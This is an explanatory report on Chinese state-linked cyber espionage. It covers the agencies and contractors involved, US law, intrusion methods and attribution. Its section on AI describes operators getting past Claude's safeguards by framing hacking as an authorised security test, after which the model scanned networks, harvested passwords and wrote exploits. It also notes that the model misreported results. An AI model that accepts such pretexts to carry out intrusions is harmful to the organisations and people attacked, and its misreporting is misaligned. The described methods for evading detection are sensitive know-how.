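# Chinese state-linked cyber espionage and data theft: the evidence, its scale and what it means for AI security

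## Who carries out cyber espionage for China, and what counts as theft?

Cyber espionage is the secret taking of information from other people's computers and networks, and many states practise it. Since the early 2000s, American officials, prosecutors and private security firms have attributed a long series of intrusions to people working for the Chinese state, which denies the accusation. The term "cyber espionage" is used for four activities, which differ in who is harmed, what the intruder wants and how other governments react.

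Spying on governments is the oldest kind. Between June and September 2018, according to a Justice Department indictment, hackers sent more than 10,000 malicious emails to senior American officials and their advisers, including people at the White House and senators of both parties. Reading such officials' email reveals what their government knows and plans. Commercial theft gives a company a competitor's designs, formulas or source code, so it can make the product without paying for the research. Bulk collection of personal data means copying the records of very many people at once, for example from an insurer or a hotel chain. By combining these records, an intelligence service can pick out the few people who interest it.

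Gaining access to infrastructure so as to be able to sabotage it later hardly counts as espionage. The best-known group doing this is the one Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the American cyber-defence agency CISA issued with the National Security Agency and the FBI in February 2024, is the fullest official account of it. The agencies had found the group inside the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in territories including Guam. In some cases it had been there for at least five years. The intruders took very little. They copied the file that holds a network's account names and scrambled passwords, came back months or years later to copy it again, and otherwise mostly looked around. In one confirmed case they reached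 an industrial control system and could have moved on to another.

The agencies concluded from this conduct, with high confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023, but with medium confidence (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026). The purpose is an inference, since the agencies described access and preparation but no sabotage. In October 2026 researchers traced a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks, for which the group had built a new relay network after an American crackdown (DiMolfetta, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, 2026). Kapko reported that the group had entered hundreds of infrastructure networks (*Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, 2026).

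One intrusion can serve several of these purposes. Another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies and sought call records, a common target for spies. Yet CISA's *People's Republic of China Threat Overview and Advisories* lists Salt Typhoon alongside Volt Typhoon as a group whose methods and targets go beyond traditional espionage. Access to a telephone network could be used to listen to calls or, later, to shut the network down.

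### The services and their contractors

Three arms of the Chinese state appear repeatedly in the charges and official warnings. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence service, and its provincial and city bureaus run their own operations. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, moved its cyber units into a new Cyberspace Force in 2024. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lin (2026), the head of a technology company, gives a rough division of labour. The MSS mostly seeks foreign intelligence and long-term, covert access. The MPS more often pursues domestic control and critics abroad, and the PLA collects information for military modernisation and planning. The PLA gets less public attention than the MSS. When the FBI and Britain's MI5 issued a notice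 about Chinese military intelligence in June 2026, The Washington Times (2026) called it a rare public identification.

Prosecutors in Texas allege that a regional bureau of the MSS worked through a private firm. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, officers of the Shanghai bureau directed Xu Zewei, who worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock. On 19 February 2020, Xu allegedly told an officer that he had broken into the network of a Texas research university. Three days later, the officer told him to open the mailboxes of virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents. Italy extradited Xu to the United States in April 2026. Prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations in court.

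Much more is known about a rival contractor, Anxun, because its files were leaked. Anxun was founded in Shanghai and uses the English name i-Soon. On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user posted more than 570 of its documents, images and chat logs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press, whose report ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, by the security firm HarfangLab, noted that internet addresses in the files matched hacking campaigns that researchers already knew about. The firm found no sign of tampering, but warned that many of the files are sales documents and may contain exaggerated claims.

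i-Soon sold access to a victim's network, or the data from it, or a finished analysis of the data. It also sold tools to customers who wanted to do the hacking themselves. Most of the buyers were provincial or local police, with some provincial state security agencies, according to The Star's *Hackers for sale* (2024). Germany's domestic intelligence service found a military category in the contract books too, as it set out in the BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024). Some contracts were quite specific: Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024) describes military and police customers ordering the contents of particular email accounts.

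The company charged modest prices. The Star Tribune reported that a local authority in southwest China paid under $15,000 for access to a closed website of Vietnam's traffic police, and that software for hacking accounts on X and running disinformation campaigns cost $100,000. For $278,000, a customer could buy the personal information behind accounts on platforms such as Telegram and Facebook. The BfV found 22 products on the company's lists, priced at 30,000 to 800,000 yuan each (about €3,500 to €103,000).

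The company was not especially skilled either. HarfangLab judged its methods, mostly deceptive emails, to be crude, and thought its customers had more trouble sorting stolen data than getting it. In several cases its staff broke in on their own initiative, took a few documents as samples and then looked for a buyer. The company also had competitors, and a note in the files marks Britain's foreign ministry as already taken by another contractor.

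In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against twelve people: eight i-Soon employees, two MPS officers and two freelance hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. Prosecutors allege in the *Sealed Indictment* that i-Soon worked with at least 43 MSS or MPS bureaus and charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, plus extra for analysing the contents. They say i-Soon knocked a New York newspaper's website offline in December 2016 at the direction of an MPS officer in Chengdu, and the next year sold the police a spreadsheet of internet addresses inside China from which people had visited the site. They allege that i-Soon staff also hacked on speculation, getting into about 200 email accounts at an American religious organisation, and that members of the conspiracy then offered access to the MSS and MPS. Other attempts allegedly failed, including deceptive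 emails to more than a hundred accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The freelancers seem to have worked mainly for money. Yin told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "mess with the American military" and hoped to buy a car with the proceeds, according to the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks*. Prosecutors say that Zhou sold data Yin stole, some of it through i-Soon, and that only some of the pair's customers had links to the Chinese government or military. They also tie Yin to the breach of the US Treasury in late 2024.

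All twelve were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and no court has tested the evidence. The leak and the indictment agree on how the market works, though they may not be independent, since the indictment came second. The Associated Press had found little about the United States in the leaked files (Fortune, 2025), whereas the indictment lists a series of American victims. If both sources are broadly right, "China hacked X" can mean that an officer ordered the intrusion, or that a contractor carried it out, guessing that an officer would pay for it. The term "state-linked" covers both cases. The arrangement suits the buyers, who need not recruit hackers or develop tools, and, as the BfV points out, it makes operations harder to trace to a particular agency.

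### Why one group has many names

When several intrusions share a server, a piece of malware or a habit, analysts at a security firm may treat them as the work of one group and give it a label. Analysts at another firm see different victims and traces, and use their own label. Mandiant, an American firm, numbers its groups as "advanced persistent threats", or APTs, regardless of country. Other firms use names that indicate the country.

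| Firm | How it names Chinese groups | Volt Typhoon | APT27 (Yin and Zhou) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Typhoon | Volt Typhoon | Silk Typhoon |
| CrowdStrike | Panda | Vanguard Panda | Emissary Panda |
| Secureworks | Bronze | Bronze Silhouette | Bronze Union |
| Mandiant | APT and a number, or UNC and a number if not yet classified | UNC3236 | APT27 |

These labels are not exact synonyms. Silk Typhoon, for example, covers two sets of defendants. The Justice Department gives it as another name for APT27, but it is also Microsoft's current name for Hafnium, the group behind a mass break-in to Exchange email servers in 2021. Prosecutors have charged Xu, the Shanghai contractor, with taking part in that break-in. A single company can also have several labels, and the FBI lists eight names under which researchers had tracked i-Soon's activity. Contractors also sell their tools, so people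 who have never met can use the same malware.

### What American law and diplomacy treat as theft

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, in sections 1831 and 1832 of the federal criminal code. For either one, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret. Information qualifies if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant knowingly stole it, copied it without permission, or received it knowing it was stolen. The Act also covers attempts and conspiracies.

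Economic espionage, under section 1831, also requires that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Trade secret theft, under section 1832, does not require a link to a foreign government. Prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the act would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum sentence is 10 years.

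The difference matters when counting cases. In November 2026 a jury convicted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on ten of twelve counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Morales, *Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud*, 2026). A conviction for trade secret theft does not establish that the Chinese government ordered the theft or gained from it. Convictions for economic espionage are rarer, though a jury found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of both crimes in January 2026. Contract hackers often face neither charge. The nine counts against Xu, for example, are for fraud, computer intrusion and identity theft, none of which has to involve a trade secret.

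The main intergovernmental text on cyber theft is an understanding that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. Each side promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover spying on governments. The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, set up a hotline for urgent cases, and support work on international norms. The understanding was a political commitment with no penalties, and analysts disagree about how much theft it prevented.

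That omission was deliberate. Governments that can spy on each other generally do, no treaty plainly forbids it in peacetime, and a state that knows its rival's intentions may be less likely to go to war by mistake. But when a state steals on behalf of a company, it transfers wealth from the firm that paid for the research to one that did not, and it weakens the incentive to do research. American officials have long distinguished between these two kinds of spying. They maintained the distinction after documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the National Security Agency spying on Huawei and on Petrobras, the Brazilian state oil company, saying that the agency does not give what it collects to American firms.

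Critics see the American distinction between spying for the state and stealing to help companies as convenient for a country that already leads in technology and whose large companies are private. In China, where the state owns much of industry, helping the state and helping a company can be the same act. The distinction is also hard to apply because it depends on the purpose of a theft, and investigators can often establish which files left a network but seldom why they were taken. By American reasoning, the plans of a fighter jet are a fair target if stolen for military use, even though the manufacturer loses its research whatever the purpose. Lin argues that in the Chinese system the distinction between commercial and military data means less in practice than it appears to in law.

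Artificial intelligence makes the difficulty acute, because the same model can serve a bank or an army. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts its training data well. That data is usually an enormous collection of text, code and images. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer, and some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In distillation, someone puts many questions to a finished model and trains another model on the answers, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities. This requires neither a copy of the weights nor a break-in. Weights that a company guards closely fit the legal definition of a trade secret fairly well, but answers that it sells to any paying customer fit much less well, so theft is probably harder to prove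 for distillation than for copied weights.

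## How do the intrusions work?

Most of the intrusions that American and allied agencies have described follow a similar course. The intruders find a way into a network, disguise where their traffic comes from, collect passwords, move from machine to machine until they reach what they want, and copy it out. Every step leaves traces. Defenders miss them mostly because the traces look like ordinary work or appear on equipment that nobody monitors.

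### Finding a way in

Many intrusions begin at an edge device, such as a router, firewall or remote-access server, which sits between a private network and the internet. Anyone on the internet can send traffic to such a device, and staff passwords often pass through it. Companies protect their laptops and servers with monitoring software that records what programs do and flags suspicious ones. Most edge devices can't run that software because the manufacturer locks the operating system, and they store few logs. Defenders could still spot an administrator account that nobody on the staff created, or a firewall that starts opening connections to machines inside the network, but only if they copy the device's logs elsewhere and read them, which many organisations never do.

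Intruders usually take over an edge device through a flaw in its software. If the flaw is a zero-day, the manufacturer has no fix yet and even a careful customer is vulnerable. Once a fix is released, attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, then target customers who have not updated. Attackers can often get in using old flaws. In August 2025 American and allied agencies reported that the hackers behind the Salt Typhoon telephone intrusions were succeeding with publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had seen no zero-days. Another China-aligned group, Earth Krahang, used generative AI to turn a published demonstration of a flaw in a WordPress plug-in into a tool that scans for vulnerable servers in bulk, according to TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), a security vendor's survey of state-aligned hacking.

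Breaking in through a supplier can be easier than attacking the target directly. In December 2024 intruders used a key stolen from BeyondTrust, which sells remote technical support, to reach workstations at the US Treasury. The Treasury had little reason to suspect the connection because it came from a company it paid for remote support. BeyondTrust discovered the theft and told the Treasury.

Attackers still commonly use deceptive email, and some now build trust with their targets first. SHADOW-EARTH-068, a group that TrendAI tracks, targets shipbuilders, chip factories and logistics firms. Its members posed as business contacts and kept up email conversations for weeks before sending any malware. The early messages contain nothing for an email filter to catch, and by the time the malicious file arrives, the employee is familiar with the sender. The group also tampered with legitimate websites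 so that visitors saw a false certificate error, in one of four languages, and an offer to download a "CertFixer".

### China's rule on reporting software flaws

Zero-days are valuable because few people know about them, and since 2021 Chinese law has given the state early knowledge of many of them. That July, China's internet regulator, industry ministry and police ministry (the MPS) issued rules on security flaws in network products. A company that supplies such products in China must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, including the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics. The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but don't require it. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before a fix exists, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

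Two days is seldom long enough to write and distribute a fix, so the ministry will often learn of a flaw while every customer is still vulnerable. The rules require the ministry to pass reports from its database to the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, and to a notification centre under the MPS, whose bureaus allegedly bought stolen email from i-Soon. The rules do not mention intelligence agencies, but *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), found that CNCERT shares flaw information with partner organisations, including the Beijing bureau of the MSS.

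The evidence that hackers then use these flaws is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that China-based groups had used more zero-days over the past year, and thought the new rule was a likely reason. The timing is consistent with this, but researchers were finding more zero-days from all kinds of attackers in that period. The security firm Recorded Future studied a separate flaw database run by the MSS. It found in 2017 that the database tended to publish serious flaws late, including some that Chinese groups were exploiting, and in 2018 that someone had altered publication dates, which concealed the delay. This suggests that the MSS was sorting flaws by their usefulness before the rule existed. Researchers have not publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack.

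Chinese officials take the duty to report software flaws seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used on servers worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Microsoft used to send some Chinese security firms advance samples of attack code so that they could protect their customers. After a wave of attacks on its SharePoint software in 2025, it stopped doing so for firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government.

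A government can have an innocent reason for such a rule, since it has its own networks to protect. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use after an internal review. Since September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours if attackers are already exploiting them, but the Chinese rule also covers flaws that nobody has yet used. The claim that the MSS can see the reports seems well supported. It is reasonable to infer that the MSS turns them into attacks, since it would be odd for an intelligence service to ignore them.

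### Hiding where the traffic comes from

A login from an address in Chengdu would alarm most American companies, so intruders send their traffic through a relay network of hijacked or rented devices. The victim sees a connection from somebody's home broadband, perhaps in the same city. Blocking that address does little because the intruders can use another device the next day. Blocking the whole internet provider would cut off employees who work from home.

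Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, ran a network of infected devices as a business. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced in *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* that the FBI had taken control of the network. It included more than 200,000 home and small-office routers, internet cameras, video recorders and storage drives around the world, all infected with malware. Customers logged in to an online application, picked a device and chose from a menu of commands, using a tool called "vulnerability-arsenal". The application carried the name KRLab, one of the company's main public brands.

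Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network operator Lumen, discovered the network in July 2023 and described it as having three layers. The infected devices formed the outermost layer. Servers in the middle layer infected the devices and sent them instructions, and the operators managed those servers from the third. The malware ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it. A typical device stayed in the network for about 17 days, but the operators could keep infecting more because millions of old routers and cameras no longer get security updates.

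Few people could detect the hijacking. Hijacked cameras kept working, so their owners had little reason to suspect anything, and a company under attack saw only the last device in the chain. Lumen, which carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, could see thousands of unrelated devices contacting the same servers.

With a court's permission, the FBI took over the control servers and sent the malware a command that disabled it. Someone tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's servers with traffic, but failed. The FBI concluded that Integrity Technology had carried out the intrusions that Microsoft attributes to Flax Typhoon, a group that has targeted government agencies, universities and manufacturers, mainly in Taiwan. So the company apparently used the network itself as well as selling access to it. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025, and the company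 rejected the accusations.

Disabling the malware does not repair the devices, and relay networks tend to come back, as Volt Typhoon's did. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that APT27, which prosecutors link to the freelancers Yin and Zhou, has used Google's Gemini model to speed up work on tools that were probably for a relay network. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains behind a scanner and a relay that belonged to another contractor group, QTFY, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026).

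### Working inside the network, and staying there

Once inside a network, many Chinese groups use as little malware as they can and rely on the administrative tools that come with Windows, a practice known as "living off the land". An intruder who copies the password file, as Volt Typhoon did repeatedly, can crack some of the passwords elsewhere and log back in using a staff account. A defender might notice an administrator logging in at three in the morning or from a machine that person never uses. But real administrators run the same commands every day, so an organisation that has never recorded its normal activity cannot tell them from intruders.

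The intruders also need to send instructions to any malware they install. Defenders used to look for connections to unfamiliar servers, so some groups have moved this traffic to services the victim already uses. TrendAI reports that Earth Baxia, which targets governments in Southeast Asia and the wider Indo-Pacific, uses malware that reads instructions from the subject lines of unsent email drafts in Microsoft 365. The malware writes the results into draft replies and moves files through OneDrive. This traffic goes to the same Microsoft servers as everyone else's, so a ministry could not block it without blocking its own office software. Another group, SHADOW-EARTH-067, uses OneDrive and OneNote in a similar way. If it loses those channels, its malware looks up new settings in notes attached to transactions on a public blockchain, where nobody can delete them.

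That group also switches off the software meant to detect it. Windows will load a driver, the small program that operates a piece of hardware, if a recognised company has signed it. The intruders install a genuine signed driver with a known flaw, then use the flaw to reach the core of the operating system and disable the monitoring there. Defenders may then see only that one machine has stopped sending reports, which also happens when someone switches a machine off or an update goes wrong.

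Intruders who log in with real passwords can leave and come back, and some stay for years. Google put the average stay in the BRICKSTORM intrusions at 393 days. Many companies delete their logs well before that, so the records of the original break-in are often gone by the time anyone looks. The victim can then establish that someone was in the network, but not how the intruders got in or everything they took.

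Exfiltration, the removal of the data, should be the easiest stage to detect, because it is unusual for a server that normally receives files to suddenly send out many gigabytes. Intruders therefore compress the data and send it in smaller pieces, often to a cloud storage service, where it looks like a backup. They also encrypt it to hide the contents from the victim's filters. If the victim keeps its email in a supplier's cloud, the stolen messages never cross the victim's network.

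### Storm-0558: from a stolen key to officials' email

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and believes is based in China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts, published its investigation of the case as *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

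Storm-0558 could get into email accounts without passwords because it had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When someone signs in to Microsoft's email, the company issues a token, a digital pass that the mail server accepts for a time in place of the password. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore make a valid token for any account it covers.

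Two other failures made the theft much worse. First, Microsoft did not retire the key in March 2021 as planned. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped after the process caused a large outage that year, and did not set up an automatic system instead. Second, the software that checked tokens for business and government email did not properly check which kind of account a key was for. The stolen key was meant only for personal accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, but the software still accepted tokens that the hackers had signed with it.

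State Department analysts found the intrusion on 15 June 2023 through an alert they had written, "Big Yellow Taxi", which flagged unusual patterns in a log of opened messages. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a more expensive licence. Victims without it had almost no way to notice the intrusion, because the forged tokens were technically valid and the intruders read the messages on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft later made the log available to more customers.

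Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post suggesting that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, that the automatic record of the crash had mistakenly included the key, and that the hackers had found the record through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs to prove this. It had also never found a crash record containing the key, but did not say so publicly until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about a correction. According to the Board, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. The Board called the intrusion preventable and judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It could not say when the key was stolen, or what else the hackers might have done with it before June 2023.

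### What AI has changed

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to hack (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and called the group GTG-1002. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

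The operators built a framework around Claude Code, a version of the model that can run commands on a computer. They chose the targets, and the framework divided each attack into small jobs. Claude scanned the target's systems, looked for flaws, tried passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the next stage. To get past Claude's safeguards, they told it that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test. The attacks mostly used ordinary open-source tools. Claude also made mistakes, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

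Outside researchers complained that they could check very little of this. Security firms normally publish the network addresses and file traces of an intrusion, so that others can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none, did not name the victims and did not explain why it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the group. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who pointed out the missing traces. He thought existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools anyway. Anthropic also had to correct its account of the attack's speed. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands in total, often several per second. China's foreign ministry said the company had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry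 out cybercrimes* (2025).

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Anthropic's own estimate of the share of tactical operations only, and leaves out the human work of building the framework. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) says the episode looked like an experiment on behalf of the MSS that was error-prone and noisy but sometimes successful.

Later cases make the basic story easier to believe, though they do not confirm who GTG-1002 was. In the first half of 2026 TrendAI found Claude Code running inside an organisation in Thailand, where it scanned the network and collected passwords by itself. Someone had told the model that this was a legitimate test. TrendAI thought a China-aligned group might be responsible but was not sure. In July up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems. They broke into at least 85 accounts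 and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli security firm Dream, whose findings Lee summarises. These attackers had also described the job as an authorised test. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the AI-agent intrusion but did not say who was behind it. Dream could not tell which model the attackers had used.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a fuller account of another group, GTG-10007. Its members were Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also had Claude look for new flaws around the clock. Claude read the software of network appliances, guessed where a flaw might be,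 wrote an exploit, tested it on a copy in the group's lab and tried again if it failed. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

If even half of those were real, a few students were producing what used to take a team of specialists, and for the devices that defenders find hardest to monitor. It is less clear whether they were working for the state. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that some of the material it gathered matched state intelligence priorities, but also says that the group's hands-on break-ins were all against victims inside China, which would be unusual for a foreign intelligence service. In the same report, Anthropic listed technical traces for several of the Russian-speaking and criminal groups, but not for this one.

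More experienced groups seem to use AI for the dull parts of the job. Uren points to SilkParasite, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia. The security firm Bitdefender links it to China with medium confidence. The group has seven families of remote-control malware, written in several programming languages. Two of them look like separate versions of one design, and Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI the same specification twice, though it says the resemblance is not proof. Having so many families means that a defender who finds one may miss the others, and that publishing their details sets the group back less than it once would have. Another group, Earth Naga, which TrendAI associates with Flax Typhoon, carelessly left the AI's replies to its prompts in its malware as comments.

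Anthropic could catch the groups that used Claude because their requests passed through its computers. Hackers can avoid that check by running open-weight models on computers they choose. In September 2026 Google reported suspected activity by UNC6508, a China-linked group that has spent years spying on academic, medical and military research institutions. The group appeared to be running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The victim then pays for the computing, and no AI company sees the prompts. A defender could look for unexplained use of expensive chips. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations, according to The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*.

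Chinese models may give Chinese groups similar cover. Lee reports that the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 saw state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware. Lee adds that the Chinese developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal misuse of their models. The published cases therefore over-represent hackers who used American services, and Chinese groups probably use AI more than the reports suggest.

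Companies disagree about how far the automation has gone. Dream called the July attack on Taiwan nearly autonomous. Google said in September that it had yet to see a fully autonomous attack on a real target, and that a China-linked group had only tried to build a system for one with Gemini. In November it announced the first fully automated attack, but attributed it to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Their system was fast and left obvious traces. It attacked flaws that already had fixes (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). AI can now study a software update, work out which flaw it repairs and write an attack without human help, so customers have less time to install the fix. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that such attacks use no groundbreaking methods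 but exploit unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale (Mancini, 2026, *Google: "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived"*).

Laboratory tests show more clearly what a model can do alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get into them. In April 2026, a model got all the way through one of these networks for the first time, though it was small and weakly defended.

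The conditions favoured the model because the network lacked defensive tools that a real company would have, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. The lack of a penalty is the largest difference for a spy, who must avoid alerts to stay in a network for years. The automated attacks that investigators have found so far were mostly noisy.

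## How is an intrusion traced to China, and how sure can one be?

A company that discovers a break-in usually has some malware, a list of internet addresses and a partial record of what the intruders did. To trace the break-in to the MSS, investigators have to link these traces to other intrusions, link those to a person or an office, and then find out whom that person or office works for. They have less evidence to go on at each step. Security firms are good at grouping related intrusions but much worse at finding out who ordered them, which intelligence agencies and police are better placed to do.

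### The evidence, and how it can mislead

Malware is the most obvious clue, but different groups can use the same program. Many Chinese groups have used a remote-control program called PlugX, so finding it on a computer does little to identify the group responsible. In an affidavit published by the Justice Department, an FBI agent seeking a court's permission to delete PlugX from American computers tied only a "particular variant" of it to the group known as Mustang Panda.

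A programmer's odd habits can narrow the search further. Researchers found the same unusual command for identifying a network connection in FCN, a Chinese commercial tool, and in a file linked to a covert relay network. Cyber Security News (2026) cautioned that the overlap does not show that everyone who used FCN was working for the state. Programmers also copy each other's code, and some forge clues. The Russian military hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics gave their malware a header copied from a North Korean program. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, exposed the forgery because the header did not match the code beneath it.

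When each group rented its own servers, finding the same server in several intrusions was good evidence that one group was behind them. Now several groups may share a relay network, and some take over other groups' servers. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that the Russian group Turla had been spying through servers it had taken over from Iranian hackers. Lumen spent a year tracking the relay network of the contractor group QTFY and saw the network's administrators logging in from addresses in Nanjing. Its researchers warned that an address alone cannot show where an operator is, and wrote only that the supplier "may originate from Nanjing".

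Intruders who log in from nine to six and stop for lunch are probably doing it as a job, and their hours suggest a time zone. But China uses a single time zone that it shares with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. Language settings also help, though intruders who know that investigators check them can change them.

The choice of targets is stronger evidence when few governments would care about the victim. A group that reads the email of Tibetan exiles is probably working for Beijing, but every large intelligence service would like to read the State Department's email. Analysts can also reason in a circle, by labelling a group Chinese and then noticing the victims that fit the label.

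Operators' mistakes are often more useful than all of this. PwC's analysts learned a good deal about Red Lamassu, a China-based group that spies on telephone companies and governments in Asia, by finding a folder of its tools that anyone on the internet could open (PwC, *Open Directory, Open Season*, 2026). Someone could plant a mistake to mislead investigators, but planting a consistent set of them over several years would be hard.

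Intercepted communications can show who gave the orders, which technical traces leave open. Slides from the Snowden leak, which *Der Spiegel* published in 2015, describe NSA staff breaking into machines that Chinese hackers used and tracing the hackers to the PLA's signals-intelligence department. Governments rarely publish such material, because the target would then cut off the access. Leaks such as the i-Soon files also provide inside evidence, but the leaker chooses what to include. Defectors are riskier sources still, since they want asylum and have a reason to exaggerate. Wang Liqiang told Australian journalists in 2019 that he had worked on Chinese operations against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Chinese police called him a convicted fraudster, and Australian officials reportedly thought he was a minor figure at most.

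A good attribution combines several of these clues, and they need to be independent, because ten clues from the same server count as only one.

### What "high confidence" means

American intelligence agencies use "high confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, and they state the probability separately. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. Confidence depends on how many good sources the analysts have, whether the sources agree, and how much the analysts had to assume. Analysts can therefore have high confidence in a judgement that something is only likely.

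The agencies have warned in published estimates that a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. In October 2002 they had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it was not.

Security firms also state how confident they are, but they share no common scale, so one firm's "high" may be another's "medium". Each confidence level applies only to a specific claim. Microsoft's medium confidence about Volt Typhoon, for example, covered the group's purpose and not its nationality. If a company gives no reasons for its confidence, as Anthropic did not for GTG-1002, readers can judge the claim only by how much they trust the company.

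### A ladder of proof

Allegations against Chinese hackers come in several legal and political forms. Each form has to pass a different check before anyone publishes it.

| Step | Who makes the claim | What it has to pass | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor report | A security firm | The firm's own review; outsiders can test any traces it publishes | Mandiant on Unit 61398, 2013 |
| Official statement | One government | Internal review, usually secret | The FBI's count of Hafnium victims |
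| Joint statement | Several governments | Each government's review, often of shared intelligence | The statements on Exchange, July 2021 |
| Sworn affidavit | An investigator, under oath | A judge must find probable cause; nobody argues the other side | QTFY, 2026 |
| Indictment | A grand jury | Probable cause again; the jurors normally hear only the prosecutors | Xu Zewei |
| Conviction | A jury or judge, or the defendant by pleading guilty | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, or an admission in court | Su Bin, 2016 |

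Probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe something, which is far short of proof. Convictions for hacking on China's behalf are rare because the accused are usually in China. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman arrested in Canada, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal military aircraft data.

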